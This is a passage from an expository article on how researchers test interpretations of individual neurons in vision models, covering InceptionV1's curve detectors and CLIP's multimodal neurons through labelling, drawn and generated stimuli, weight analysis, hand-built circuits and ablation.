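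Images connected with black and gay rights had strongly negative pre-activations, but the sample contained only four of them. The researchers therefore searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each, without looking at the activations first. Most of these images had pre-activations between about three and six standard deviations below zero. It was good practice to check this unexpected pattern on new images, and the pattern would not have shown up among the neuron's top-activating examples.

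The images that activated the mental illness neuron most strongly were all associated with negative mental states, including words such as "depression" and "anxiety". Sad or stressed faces, drugs and the names of negative emotions activated it more weakly. Many images with negative pre-activations showed pets, travel or sporting events. The plot supports a consistent theme, but the label is debatable because "low mood" would fit much of the range at least as well as "mental illness". This is partly why the researchers discuss the neuron alongside those for emotions.

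The third neuron responds to Africa, and "Ghana" is the country name that activates it most strongly. The article introduces it as the East Africa neuron, though Ghana is in West Africa. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national markers such as website domains and maps. At medium activations, which are much more common, the neuron seemed to respond mostly to ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggested that flags are strong but rare evidence of region, while every picture of people contains weak evidence in their appearance.

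Someone who saw only this neuron's top-activating examples would reasonably call it a detector of African flags and names. That description would leave out its response to people's ethnicity, which matters more to anyone worried about bias in CLIP. It might also leave out most of the neuron's output, since medium activations may be common enough to outweigh the strong ones under the $a\,p(a)$ weighting.

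The Africa neuron is the best argument for labelling the full range, because its top images were misleading. For 3b:379, the moderate activations turned out to be weaker versions of the strong ones, so the top images were a fair guide, but the researchers could not have known that without looking.

### Precision without recall

All four plots show precision at each activation level. Recall runs in the other direction, and getting from one to the other requires Bayes' rule:

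$$P(a\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid a)\,p(a)}{P(C)}.$$

The plots estimate $P(C\mid a)$, but sampling equally from every bin removes $p(a)$, which then has to be multiplied back in. Near zero, $p(a)$ is very large, so it magnifies any error in the estimate there.

In the invented example, the neuron fires for 190 of the 279 labelled curves, a recall of 68 per cent. If the 89 curve labels in the silent group were all mistakes, recall would be 100 per cent, so a labelling error rate of 1 per cent in that group could account for the entire shortfall. A small sample makes the problem worse. If the labeller saw 40 silent patches and wrongly called one of them a curve, that error would scale up to about 222 missed curves, more than the 190 that the neuron found. Precision among the strong activations would be 90 per cent in all these cases. The researchers therefore had good reason not to publish a recall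 figure, but the study also can't rule out poor recall.

A label can also have high precision and be much too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only for pets. Every image that excites it shows a pet, and therefore an animal, so the labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect precision. Recall has the opposite fault. The label "dog" is too narrow but has perfect recall, because the neuron fires for every dog. (The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall", because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) The researchers also doubled the number of images carrying a correct label by adding it to others at random. Precision never fell, and they advise against relying on it alone. Precision could likewise be high for "related to Donald Trump" and "imperfect curve" even if those labels are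 too broad.

A feature can have poor recall even when its activating examples look easy to interpret. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model. Another model wrote new passages resembling the ones that activated each feature, to see whether the feature would respond. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. The passages seem to have been fair tests. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real examples themselves. Only a small minority of features failed in this way, and they were learned features in text rather than vision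 neurons.

In at least one such case in CLIP, a neuron for the United States generally does not fire for the names of American cities, which instead activate more specific neurons, such as one for the West Coast. The Europe neuron does fire for European cities. A plot could show very high precision for the United States neuron without revealing that it misses American cities.

One way to measure recall is to collect images of a person or thing and record how the neuron responds to them. Goh and colleagues did this for the Trump neuron with photographs of named people. But the images collected may not be representative. For example, a search engine's pictures of Trump are likely to be clearer than the average picture of him on the internet.

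Researchers can also score a label against a neuron's activations over the whole dataset, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. In a crowd-sourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored automatically written labels this way for 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers. The best method's labels had an average correlation with the activations of only 0.21 in one network and 0.24 in the other. Labelling errors probably lowered these figures, and a person who had studied one neuron for months should do better. Still, a short description evidently tends to capture only a small part of what a neuron does across all images. Neither the curve study nor the CLIP study calculated a comparable figure.

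On the labelling test, the Trump, mental illness and Africa neurons were validated almost as well as 3b:379. Each had hundreds of blind labels covering its full range of activation. But they had no equivalent of the attribution used on the curve detector to check which part of an image had caused the response.

The other nine curve detectors did not get their own 800 labels, but they look like rotated copies of 3b:379, so it is fairly safe to extend the result to them. The Trump neuron has no such resemblance to the holiday, brand and art-style neurons in the same article, so its result is harder to extend. Goh and colleagues chose labels for those neurons after looking at hundreds of stimuli that activated each one, which is more careful than looking only at the top ten. But nearly all of them were not tested with blind labelling across the full range of activation, and any of them could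 respond to something different at medium activation, as the Africa neuron does.

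## Drawn and controlled test images

The labelled photographs showed that strong responses from 3b:379 come from curves, but not how many curves the neuron misses. To find out, an experimenter can start with curves and record the neuron's response to each. Photographs are poorly suited to this because clear curves are rare in ImageNet and nobody has recorded their radius or orientation. Two photographs of curves also differ in lighting, texture and background, any of which could explain why one excites the neuron more. If two drawn arcs differ only in radius, any difference in the neuron's response is due to the radius.

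Neuroscientists have long tested neurons with controlled stimuli such as spots of light, moving bars and striped patterns. They vary one property of the stimulus and plot the neuron's response against it to get a tuning curve. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains that a flat curve means the response does not depend on the property, while a peak means the neuron is selective for a particular value. The review also notes the limitation that experimenters typically have to guess beforehand which property matters. For the curve detectors, optimized images and photographs had already suggested which property to vary.

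### Rotating photographs

The group's first tuning experiment, listed in *Zoom In* as joint tuning, still used photographs. As they rotated an image that excited one curve detector, its response fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose. Each detector responded most strongly at its preferred orientation, and its response fell smoothly on either side.

It would have counted against the claim that these neurons detect curves if a detector had kept firing at every angle, if it had a second peak at an unrelated angle, or if the next detector had not started firing at the angles where it should have. The researchers had chosen the photographs because they excited the first detector, so a second detector that responds to them at a different angle is probably responding to the same thing.

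The rotation experiment doesn't establish which feature the neurons respond to, because rotating a photograph turns everything in it at once. The numerals on a clock turn with the rim, so a family of detectors for tilted numerals would also fire one after another as the photograph rotates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the neurons form a family tuned to different orientations of the same feature, but weak evidence that curves cause them to fire.

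### Drawing arcs on a grid

The group then wrote a program to draw arcs of any orientation and radius, and plotted each neuron's responses across a grid of orientations and radii as a heat map. Some of these drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average over the dataset. The arcs that most excited each neuron had roughly the orientation and curvature seen in its optimized image.

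A neuron that depended on numerals or a metal rim would have responded weakly to a bare arc. The curve detectors were selective for orientation and responded to a wide range of radii. Strong responses at the wrong orientations would have been evidence against the interpretation that they detect curves, and responses to only one exact radius would have weakened the claim that they are general.

On the heat map, the region of strong response was roughly a triangle, wider for tight curves than for gentle ones, because a tight arc changes direction more over the same length. Along an arc of length $L$ and radius $r$, the direction of the line turns through $L/r$ radians. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 19 degrees if its radius is 180. A tight arc drawn somewhat off the preferred orientation therefore still has a stretch that matches it,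 while a gentle arc doesn't. The group worked this out after seeing the triangles, but they could have predicted it, since it follows directly from the claim that the neurons detect curves.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the group's series, also varied two properties of drawn images together. It tested fifteen InceptionV1 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The researchers rotated a drawn pattern of this kind, and varied the ratio between the two levels of detail to check that the preferred orientation did not depend on one arbitrary choice of pattern. Nobody had expected to find these neurons, so drawn images are also useful for features that aren't obvious in advance, as long as something else suggests what to draw.

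For the curve detectors, the group also changed the colour of the drawings and filled in the shapes. The responses were largely unaffected, which supports the claim of generality more directly than photographs could. If the responses had collapsed for the filled shapes, the neurons would have been better described as thin line detectors.

These drawings provide only part of the missing evidence about recall. They show that the neurons respond to clear arcs on a simple background, but the group was worried about faint curves in cluttered photographs. An experimenter could test those by drawing arcs onto photographs at lower and lower contrast.

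### Angles as a rival explanation

The heat maps also showed that the neurons responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which is a reason to doubt that they are specific to curves. A straight edge can be thought of as a curve of infinite radius, but the result could equally mean that the neurons respond to many shapes with the right orientation, including curves.

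The researchers could not test every possible shape, so they chose angles, two straight lines that meet at a corner, as a demanding comparison. An angle can have the same overall orientation as an arc and lie close to it, but it has no smooth bend. If angles had excited the neurons as strongly as arcs did, the bend would have been irrelevant, and it would have been wrong to interpret the neurons as curve detectors.

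The heat maps for angles showed two thin lines of activation instead of a filled triangle. Along each line, one side of the angle lay along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The neuron responded most strongly where the two lines met, at the angle most similar to that curve.

The group then rounded the corner in stages until it became an arc. The strongest response rose at every stage, and the space between the two thin lines gradually filled in. If the response had levelled off after slight rounding, or fallen as the shape became a true arc, some other description, such as "blunt corner detector", would have fitted better. This is the most convincing of the drawn experiments because the researchers changed the property in dispute and the response changed with it.

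Angles still excite the neurons to some degree. The researchers regard this as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves, which is reasonable, since an angle contains two pieces of a rough curve. But "curve detector" then describes what the neuron responds to most, and weak firing alone is poor evidence of a curve. The test also rules out only the alternative shape that the researchers drew, so it doesn't show whether a patch of fur sometimes activates the neuron.

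Drawings can mislead when used alone, as they did with 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer. On drawn curves, it looked like a detector for upward-facing arcs, with unexplained extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the group thought of it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. This made sense of the extra responses, which had been puzzling because nobody had thought to draw such objects.

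### Small changes and short lines

Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a curve detector's response by several standard deviations, which gave the triangles on the heat maps wispy edges and streaks. The group called the neurons fragile and found the same problem in much simpler edge detectors near the start of the network. The test varied only two properties, and the group suspected that someone free to change every pixel could find much worse cases.

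A shift of several standard deviations is small compared with a peak of 24, so it leaves the broad pattern intact. It matters more for weak and moderate responses, where it could determine whether the neuron fires at all. A smooth tuning curve averaged over many images would hide this. The neurons therefore typically respond to curves of many kinds, but may not respond to any particular curve.

The neurons also slightly prefer short lines at right angles to the curve. The group named this "combing" and saw it in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on photographs of places. They offered several explanations without settling on one. Wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, so the network may have learned that such lines often accompany curves. The lines might help later neurons detect fur. Or combing might be a side effect of a convenient way to build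 a curve detector.

Because of combing, the minute marks on a clock probably add to the response of 3b:379, though the drawn arcs show that the rim alone is enough to excite it. An experimenter could measure how much the marks add by drawing arcs with marks of different lengths, and then the marks without the arc. The effect seems small enough that "curve detector" is still a fair name, though a simplified one.

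Since the debate they were made for ended, researchers have reused the drawings to test learned features instead of neurons, in work from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026).

### Substitutes for a tuning curve in CLIP

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against an ordered series of stimuli. Drawn arcs can be ordered by orientation or radius, which together describe most of what matters about them, but no comparable numbers describe Spider-Man. An experimenter could blend a picture of Spider-Man into a picture of Batman, but the halfway image would be a mixture of two costumes, not a hero halfway between them.

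The nearest substitute is to hold one aspect fixed and change another. The experimenter can keep the form and change the subject, for example by printing different words in the same typeface, or keep the subject and change the form, from a photograph to a drawing to a name. Goh and colleagues ran some tests of each kind.

Chelsea Voss, one of the researchers, recorded how the neurons responded to pictures of dictionary words. These pictures contain no costumes, faces or scenery, so any response must come from the text. Before any correction, the activations for "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, where 1 is the maximum, mostly because both pictures show black letters on white. The researchers therefore subtracted the average activations over 10,000 words. "Muslims" then had a similarity of 0.52 to "Terrorist", higher than any other word that didn't contain "terror", and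 the researchers reported this as evidence of bias.

Words can also be used to distinguish responses to meaning from responses to spelling, in a contrast similar to the angle test. One neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", which have little in common except their meaning. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which mainly share their first letters. Neuron 244's response to the printed word "spider" could likewise reflect spelling as well as any connection between the hero and the animal, because the word is part of the name "Spider-Man". A strong response to "tarantula" and a weak one to words spelled like "spider" would favour meaning.

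Ranking dictionary words by how strongly they activate a neuron is, in one respect, like listing its top-activating photographs. The researchers found that 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5 per cent, had place-related words in all five top positions. This count missed neurons with less explicit words, such as "hockey" for Canada. They put the true share of region neurons at about 4 per cent, or perhaps 8 per cent on a looser definition, so although the stimuli don't depend on judgement, the count depends on it heavily.

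Maps come closer to a real tuning curve because an experimenter can vary location continuously. A neuron has an output for every position in the image, so a single unlabelled world map shows how its response changes from place to place. Within the appropriate region, the neurons fired most strongly around distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Guinea for Africa.

A neuron might fire at one spot on a map because of an accidental shape or colour. Goh and colleagues therefore considered it important that a neuron fire for the same region on several different maps and respond to the names of countries or cities there. A coastline and a printed name have almost no visual features in common, so the same accidental feature is unlikely to explain both responses. These checks matter most for neurons whose main subject is something else, such as one for entrepreneurship that fires weakly for California.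 A neuron can pass both checks without being purely regional. For example, an "angel" neuron responds to California on the map and to the words "Los Angeles", perhaps only because of the city's name. A regional neuron can also fail the map check, since neurons for small areas such as New York may not respond to a map of the whole world.

### Eleven people at a microphone

To test the Trump neuron, the researchers searched Google Images for named people "giving a speech at a microphone". They removed photographs that didn't show the person's face clearly and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. The eleven people included Mike Pence, Steve Bannon, Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Steve Jobs and Nelson Mandela.

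The shared setting makes this a controlled test, because all eleven medians would have been similar if microphones and lecterns had caused the response. Trump's median was the highest, and the researchers thought the others roughly followed how closely people associate each person with him.

The result is strong evidence that the neuron does not detect speeches in general. It is weaker evidence that the neuron tracks association with Trump, because the researchers chose the people themselves and judged the associations by intuition. They could have asked volunteers beforehand to rate each person's connection with Trump, or counted how often each person's name appears with his in captions. Plotting the neuron's responses against either measure would have given something much closer to a tuning curve.

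Image search favours clear pictures, and the researchers removed the unclear ones, so the test provides little evidence of how the neuron responds to Trump in the background of a blurred picture. The setting was not fully constant either, because a search query does not control what else is in a picture. For example, a photograph of Pence at a rally may include a sign with Trump's name on it, and words in a photograph can change how CLIP classifies it.

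This concern about settings is realistic, because a version of CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom behind them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues found this in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), using an AI agent to generate pictures of the same subject with and without a suspected cue. They tested the whole model's output, so the result doesn't show that any single neuron behaves this way.

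### Generated and edited images

Image generators now let researchers make pictures of almost any concept, which was difficult in 2021. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave a language model tools to generate and edit pictures and had it investigate individual neurons, including 100 from a smaller CLIP network. In one experiment, the model added antelope horns to a picture of a horse. Its descriptions of neurons often predicted their responses about as well as human experts' descriptions did, but it needed supervision to stop it from favouring its first guess or relying on a few images.

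Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, turned the idea into a simple score for neurons near the end of image classifiers. They take a proposed label, generate $N$ pictures from it, and count how many excite the neuron more than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do:

$$\text{activation rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a(x_k)>T\big].$$

$a(x_k)$ is the neuron's activation on the $k$th picture, $T$ is the threshold for the top 1 per cent, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score resembles recall because it starts from pictures of the concept.

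One neuron's top photographs suggested two labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures generated from the first label had an activation rate of 98 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for pictures generated from the second. The top photographs alone would not have been enough to choose between the labels.

For ResNet-50, labels from earlier methods had average activation rates of 45 to 58 per cent. That is far above the 1 per cent expected from ordinary photographs, but a typical label still often failed to produce a strong response. The new method reached 86 per cent, or 73 per cent without the verification step. Part of this gain is automatic, because Ji and colleagues discarded labels with below-average rates and then averaged the rest. They also excluded neurons whose strongest responses did not stand out enough from their usual ones, so the 86 per cent does not apply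 to neurons in general.

A high rate doesn't isolate the cause the way a drawn arc does. A generator prompted for a curly coat will probably draw a whole dog, and the neuron may be responding to the dog's face. Editing a photograph is closer to the curve experiments, since ideally only one thing changes. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs that strongly excited a neuron. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to nearly zero.

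The editor sometimes left the object in place or altered something unrelated. Edited images could also differ in resolution from the originals, which may have artificially lowered activations. A good control would be to have the editor remove an irrelevant object of similar size and check that the activation hardly changes. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of computer models of monkey visual neurons, used a similar control. The researchers tried many rotated and adjusted versions of each generated picture and kept the one with the best response, so they put unrelated photographs through the same procedure for comparison.

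Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their labels scored lower when the image generator used to find them differed from the one used to test them. The change made little difference on a test without generated pictures, so part of the original score came from using the same generator for both finding and testing the labels.

With these tools, someone could now test neuron 244 much more thoroughly, for example by removing the spider emblem from Spider-Man's costume, changing its colours, or putting the costume on a dog. They would need to choose the generator carefully, because some popular ones, including Stable Diffusion, process prompts with a text encoder from the CLIP family. The pictures these generators produce of Spider-Man may therefore reflect some of the associations under test.

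## Reading the weights, rebuilding the detector and intervening on neurons

In nearly every test so far, an experimenter has given the network an image and recorded a neuron's activation. Three of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* instead examine the weights that produce the activation and where it goes next. They address whether a curve detector has a rare second function and whether later layers use the detector, two questions that test images answer poorly.

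### From edges to curves

The ten curve detectors are in the fifth layer, as the group counts layers. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are small patterns of weights that respond to an edge at one orientation. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite signs, for example one for an edge dark on the left and one for an edge dark on the right. Some neurons in the second layer add both members of a pair, so they respond to the edge whichever side is darker.

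In the third layer, neurons combine edges at neighbouring positions. Edges laid end to end make a line, or a tiny curve if each turns slightly from the last. About a quarter of this layer's neurons are line detectors. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has larger curve detectors that already resemble the final ten in mixed3b. Those ten get their input mainly from the mixed3a curve detectors and from line detectors.

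*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the earlier layer's curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way from the ones they prefer. The final ten detectors don't, so something between the two layers must remove this response.

### One grid of weights

A curve detector in mixed3b receives input from a 5 by 5 patch of positions in mixed3a, so 25 weights connect it to each early curve detector, one for each offset $d$ in the pre-activation formula. When Olah and colleagues plotted these weights for two detectors with the same orientation, the positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around the arc were slightly negative or near zero. Short pieces of curve therefore excite the mixed3b neuron when they lie along a longer curve.

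An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the preferred curve is an arch, and the weights from the early arch detector are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&2&0\\2&0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with a constant $b$ of −60. A well-placed arch makes the early detector output 10 at all five marked positions. The pre-activation is then 5 × 2 × 10 − 60 = 40, and the neuron fires. A fragment that covers only two of the positions gives 2 × 2 × 10 − 60 = −20, and the neuron stays silent.

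The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative all along the arc. If those weights are −2 in the example, a busy texture with small arcs facing both ways gives 100 − 100 − 60 = −60. Without the inhibition, the texture would excite the neuron as much as a real arch does. The negative weights presumably remove the echoes too. They are also consistent with the labelled photographs, in which opposing curves produced the most negative pre-activations of 3b:379.

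The real weights have finer structure. When an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the final detector's, its positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that it matches better.

The plotted grids are a simplification, because the network does not connect the two layers directly. It first squeezes the outputs of mixed3a into a smaller set of intermediate neurons. If $u_{mj}$ is the weight from early neuron $j$ to intermediate neuron $m$, and $v_m(d)$ is the weight from there to the curve detector, the plotted weight is

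$$w_j(d)=\sum_m v_m(d)\,u_{mj}.$$

This would be exact if the intermediate neurons passed on every value, but they set negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues mention the shortcut and consider it useful anyway. The attribution pictures for 3b:379 are also approximate, because they trace the response back to mixed3a in the same way.

Reading the weights can reveal a second function that labelling photographs might miss. A labeller might never see a rare stimulus such as fur, but fur can excite the neuron only through positive weights, which researchers can read however rare the stimulus is. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing.

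They also said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Mixed3a has 256 neurons, so each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 plotted weights. In the invented example, 500 weights of 0.02 on neurons that each output 10 would contribute 100, as much as the whole arch. Inspecting the weights therefore makes it unlikely that a curve detector has a second function that depends on a few strong connections, but a function spread over hundreds of weak ones could go unnoticed.

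### Ten copies of one pattern

The curve detectors would be much harder to explain if each had its own design. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that they are close to rotated copies of one another. Let $c(x)$ be the list of the ten activations at some position in image $x$. If $R$ rotates the image around that position by one step, and $S$ moves every number one place along the list, then

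$$c(Rx)\approx S\,c(x).$$

The relation is only approximate, partly because the ten orientations are not evenly spaced.

The weights have the same symmetry. Sixteen grids of weights connect four early curve detectors to four final ones, with each set spaced at 90-degree intervals. If each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, a person needs to understand just four patterns and can rotate them to get the rest. Lines and edges also come in rotated families, so the same simplification applies at each layer. However, the researchers chose these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and other connections are presumably messier.

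Symmetry strengthens the case for extending the results for 3b:379 to the other nine neurons. If the weights into two neurons are rotated copies, and so are the neurons that feed them, the two must respond in the same way to rotated images. Like the rotation experiment, however, symmetry can't establish that the neurons detect curves.

The researchers also tested a prediction by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. The network developed curve detectors in the corresponding layer. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it, but the result suggests that rotated copies of a detector are a natural way for a network to represent curves.

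### What later layers do with the curves

The next layer, mixed4a, combines the outputs of the curve detectors to detect larger shapes. A circle detector has positive weights from each curve detector at the positions where that curve would form part of the rim. Another kind of neuron has the reverse arrangement and responds to curves that face away from a common centre. Olah and colleagues found the same arrangements between earlier layers, where detectors for smaller curves feed detectors for smaller circles. Curve detectors also contribute to neurons for spirals, object boundaries and three-dimensional shapes.

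This is good evidence for the curve interpretation because it concerns position as well as orientation. Someone who thinks 3b:379 detects clock numerals would have to explain why a circle detector gives it positive weights along only one part of the rim.

The evidence is less complete than it looks, though. The published examples are neurons that naturally involve curves, and one could probably find a few such neurons even for a detector that also had other uses. A fairer summary would report what share of all the ten detectors' outgoing weights goes to neurons with an evident use for curves. Even if that share were large, the final classification might not depend on the curve detectors, since a circle detector they feed into could itself have little influence.

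### Building a detector by hand

For *Curve Circuits*, Chris Olah built a small network and set its weights by hand according to the algorithm just described, and Nick Cammarata extended it. The network has about 50,000 parameters, but setting them by hand was manageable because most are rotated copies of a few patterns. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's curve detectors do, without any training.

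Rebuilding the detector required deciding where each positive and negative weight goes and how the layers fit together, which a vague story about edges becoming curves would not specify. A serious mistake would have shown up in the responses, so the working copy is strong evidence that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves.

The hand-built detectors cope less well with changes in colour and texture than InceptionV1's originals, so the originals must contain some mechanism that the copies lack. One candidate is a circuit in which colour-contrast neurons excite a line detector when the colour changes across the line and inhibit it when the colour changes along the line. Some of the small, unexplained weights may have a similar role.

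The copy reproduces the original neurons' selectivity for orientation and tolerance for different radii, but not all of their robustness to colour and texture. The evidence that curve detectors generalise across colours and textures therefore still has to come from tests of the original neurons.

Drawn curves are also the easiest test for a copy, because the algorithm was designed around clean arcs. A harder test would run both sets of neurons on random patches of photographs and measure how closely their activations agree, including the weak responses that were difficult to label. Two different algorithms could easily agree on clean arcs and disagree on cluttered photographs. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this particular algorithm comes from reading its weights, so the weight reading and the reconstruction are stronger together than either is alone.

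*Zoom In* proposes a stricter standard, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Combing, the slight preference for short lines at right angles to a curve, would be a good test case. Some third-layer neurons respond to an edge with lines sticking out of it, and they feed the later curve detectors. If these neurons cause the combing, weakening those connections should reduce it and leave the response to plain arcs mostly intact. *Curve Detectors* suggests that such an edit could remove combing, but does not report trying it.

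### Switching neurons off

To test whether InceptionV1 depends on its curve detectors, a researcher can set their outputs to zero and record which images the network then misclassifies. Zero is a fairly natural value to use, since the curve detector 3b:379 is usually inactive.

*Curve Detectors* lists ablation by circuit editing among the techniques that came out of the project, but doesn't report how it affected classification. Neel Nanda's list of open research problems, *200 COP in MI*, describes a similar test. According to Nanda, the researchers inserted the hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance.

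That implies that the network did worse without the real detectors, but Nanda's description is second-hand and gives no figures, and the size of the loss matters. If accuracy had fallen from 69 to 50 per cent and the copies had restored it to 65, the experiment would be strong evidence that the network needs curve detectors and that the copies can replace them. If accuracy had fallen only from 69.0 to 68.7 per cent and recovered to 68.9, someone could still say that the copies mostly restored it, but the network would hardly have needed the originals.

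A small drop in overall accuracy would also be inconclusive. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) switched off individual units in image classifiers and found that overall accuracy usually changed little, while accuracy on some categories fell significantly. Overall accuracy is an average, so if removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

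Neurons can also compensate for one another's removal. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. This is likely for curve detectors, because their preferred orientations overlap. The same paper reports that removing orientation-selective filters from early layers harms classification more than removing unselective ones. Of these general results, this is the closest to the curve case. It favours the view that the network uses its curve detectors, though it concerns a much broader class of filters.

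Later in a network, a neuron that is easy to describe may matter less than its neighbours. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a trained ResNet-50, removing neurons that respond mainly to one category did less damage than removing random ones. By contrast, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that in a model for sound, switching off neurons associated with particular classes had a clearer effect on those classes than switching off random neurons. Switching them off sometimes helped, improving the model's performance on country and pop in a test of musical genres.

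These results make it risky to infer a neuron's importance from how understandable it is. For InceptionV1, a convincing experiment would switch off all ten curve detectors together and compare the effect with switching off many random groups of ten mixed3b neurons with similar average activation. It would measure accuracy for each category to test the prediction that accuracy falls most for objects with distinctive curved outlines.

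### From CLIP's neurons to its answers

The multimodal neurons are near the end of CLIP's image encoder, so their effect on the output is easier to study than how the network builds them. Goh and colleagues traced none of them back to the pixels. Such a trace is difficult because there are more layers to cover and because some neurons are polysemantic. As Olah and colleagues point out, when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

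Goh and colleagues first trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet images from the last layer's neurons. They forced most of the probe's weights to zero, leaving about three neurons per category on average. The correct category was among the probe's top five predictions for 56.4 per cent of images. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 per cent, though they rightly call the result poor by modern standards.

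The surviving weights make sense. A bird neuron counts towards bald eagles, magpies and storks, a string-instrument neuron towards violins and banjos, and an underwater neuron towards a group of water-related categories. These groups roughly resemble the hierarchy from which ImageNet took its categories, although CLIP never received that hierarchy.

The probe shows that a few neurons carry a lot of usable information. However, the researchers trained it as a new classifier on labelled images, so its weights show what someone can extract from CLIP's neurons, not how CLIP uses them. The accuracy alone also does not show that neurons are special, so it would help to know how well a probe does with three random directions per category.

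CLIP's own answers come from comparing an image with a text. Goh and colleagues approximated the score as

$$\text{score}\approx\frac{x^{T}W\,t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

where $x$ lists the activations of the last layer's neurons, $t$ is the language side's list of numbers for the text, and $W$ is a fixed grid of weights. For a given text, $Wt$ contains one weight per neuron. A large positive weight means that the neuron's activity makes CLIP match the image to that text.

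The researchers used this to explain how CLIP recognizes more emotions than it has emotion neurons. They calculated $Wt$ for several sentences about each emotion, used a sparse classifier to find the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others, and removed some text-related neurons by hand. In the results, jealousy combines the neurons for success and grumpiness, boredom combines relaxation and grumpiness, and surprise combines celebration and shock. The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Other results suggest bias, such as a neuron for being overweight contributing to "confident".

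To check the equations, the researchers artificially raised the activation of the top neuron in each one while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This intervention is more direct evidence that a named neuron affects the output than the published circuit diagrams provide for the curve detectors.

The test is still lenient. The formula leaves out a step in which CLIP weights different positions in the image, and this omission matters least when all positions are alike, as they nearly are in a blank image. The check covered only one neuron per equation, and even if the score for "jealous" rose, the score for "angry" may have risen as much or more. The check also did not establish that CLIP relies on the neuron when it processes a photograph. The researchers could have tested this by switching the neuron off for photographs of jealous-looking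 people and seeing whether "jealous" still scored higher than other words.

The names in the equations also call for some caution, because people can find a story for many combinations, as they can for jealousy as success plus grumpiness. The equation for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, which Goh and colleagues explain by suggesting that the language side associates the period with embarrassment. A better test would be to have people who had not seen the equations match each combination of neurons to an emotion.

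### Larger interventions in later models

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues switched off neurons in a captioning model, inside the part that writes the text. That part was GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single layer converted the output of an image encoder, trained without any language, into input for GPT-J. "Multimodal" here means that the neurons turn information from an image into related words.

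For each image, the researchers took the first noun in the caption, such as "horse", and scored every neuron by

$$g = Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z},$$

where $Z$ is the neuron's output and $y$ is the model's score for the noun. The derivative measures how much the noun's score would change if the neuron's output rose slightly. Multiplying it by the actual output gives a rough estimate of how much the score would fall if the neuron were silent.

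Switching off up to 6,400 random neurons barely changed the noun's probability, while switching off the same number of top-scoring neurons reduced it by 80 per cent on average and changed the meaning of the captions. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 such neurons in each, so 6,400 is about 1.4 per cent of the total.

The random control shows that the damage does not come just from disabling thousands of neurons. But the researchers chose the other group because the score predicted it would matter for that word, so the experiment mainly confirms that the score works and provides less evidence that the neurons have the meanings people give them. Only about half of the high-scoring neurons passed a rough check for whether the words they promote are readable English, so many neurons with a large estimated effect had no obvious label. Schwettmann and colleagues also removed thousands of neurons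 at once, which can't establish that any single one is essential.

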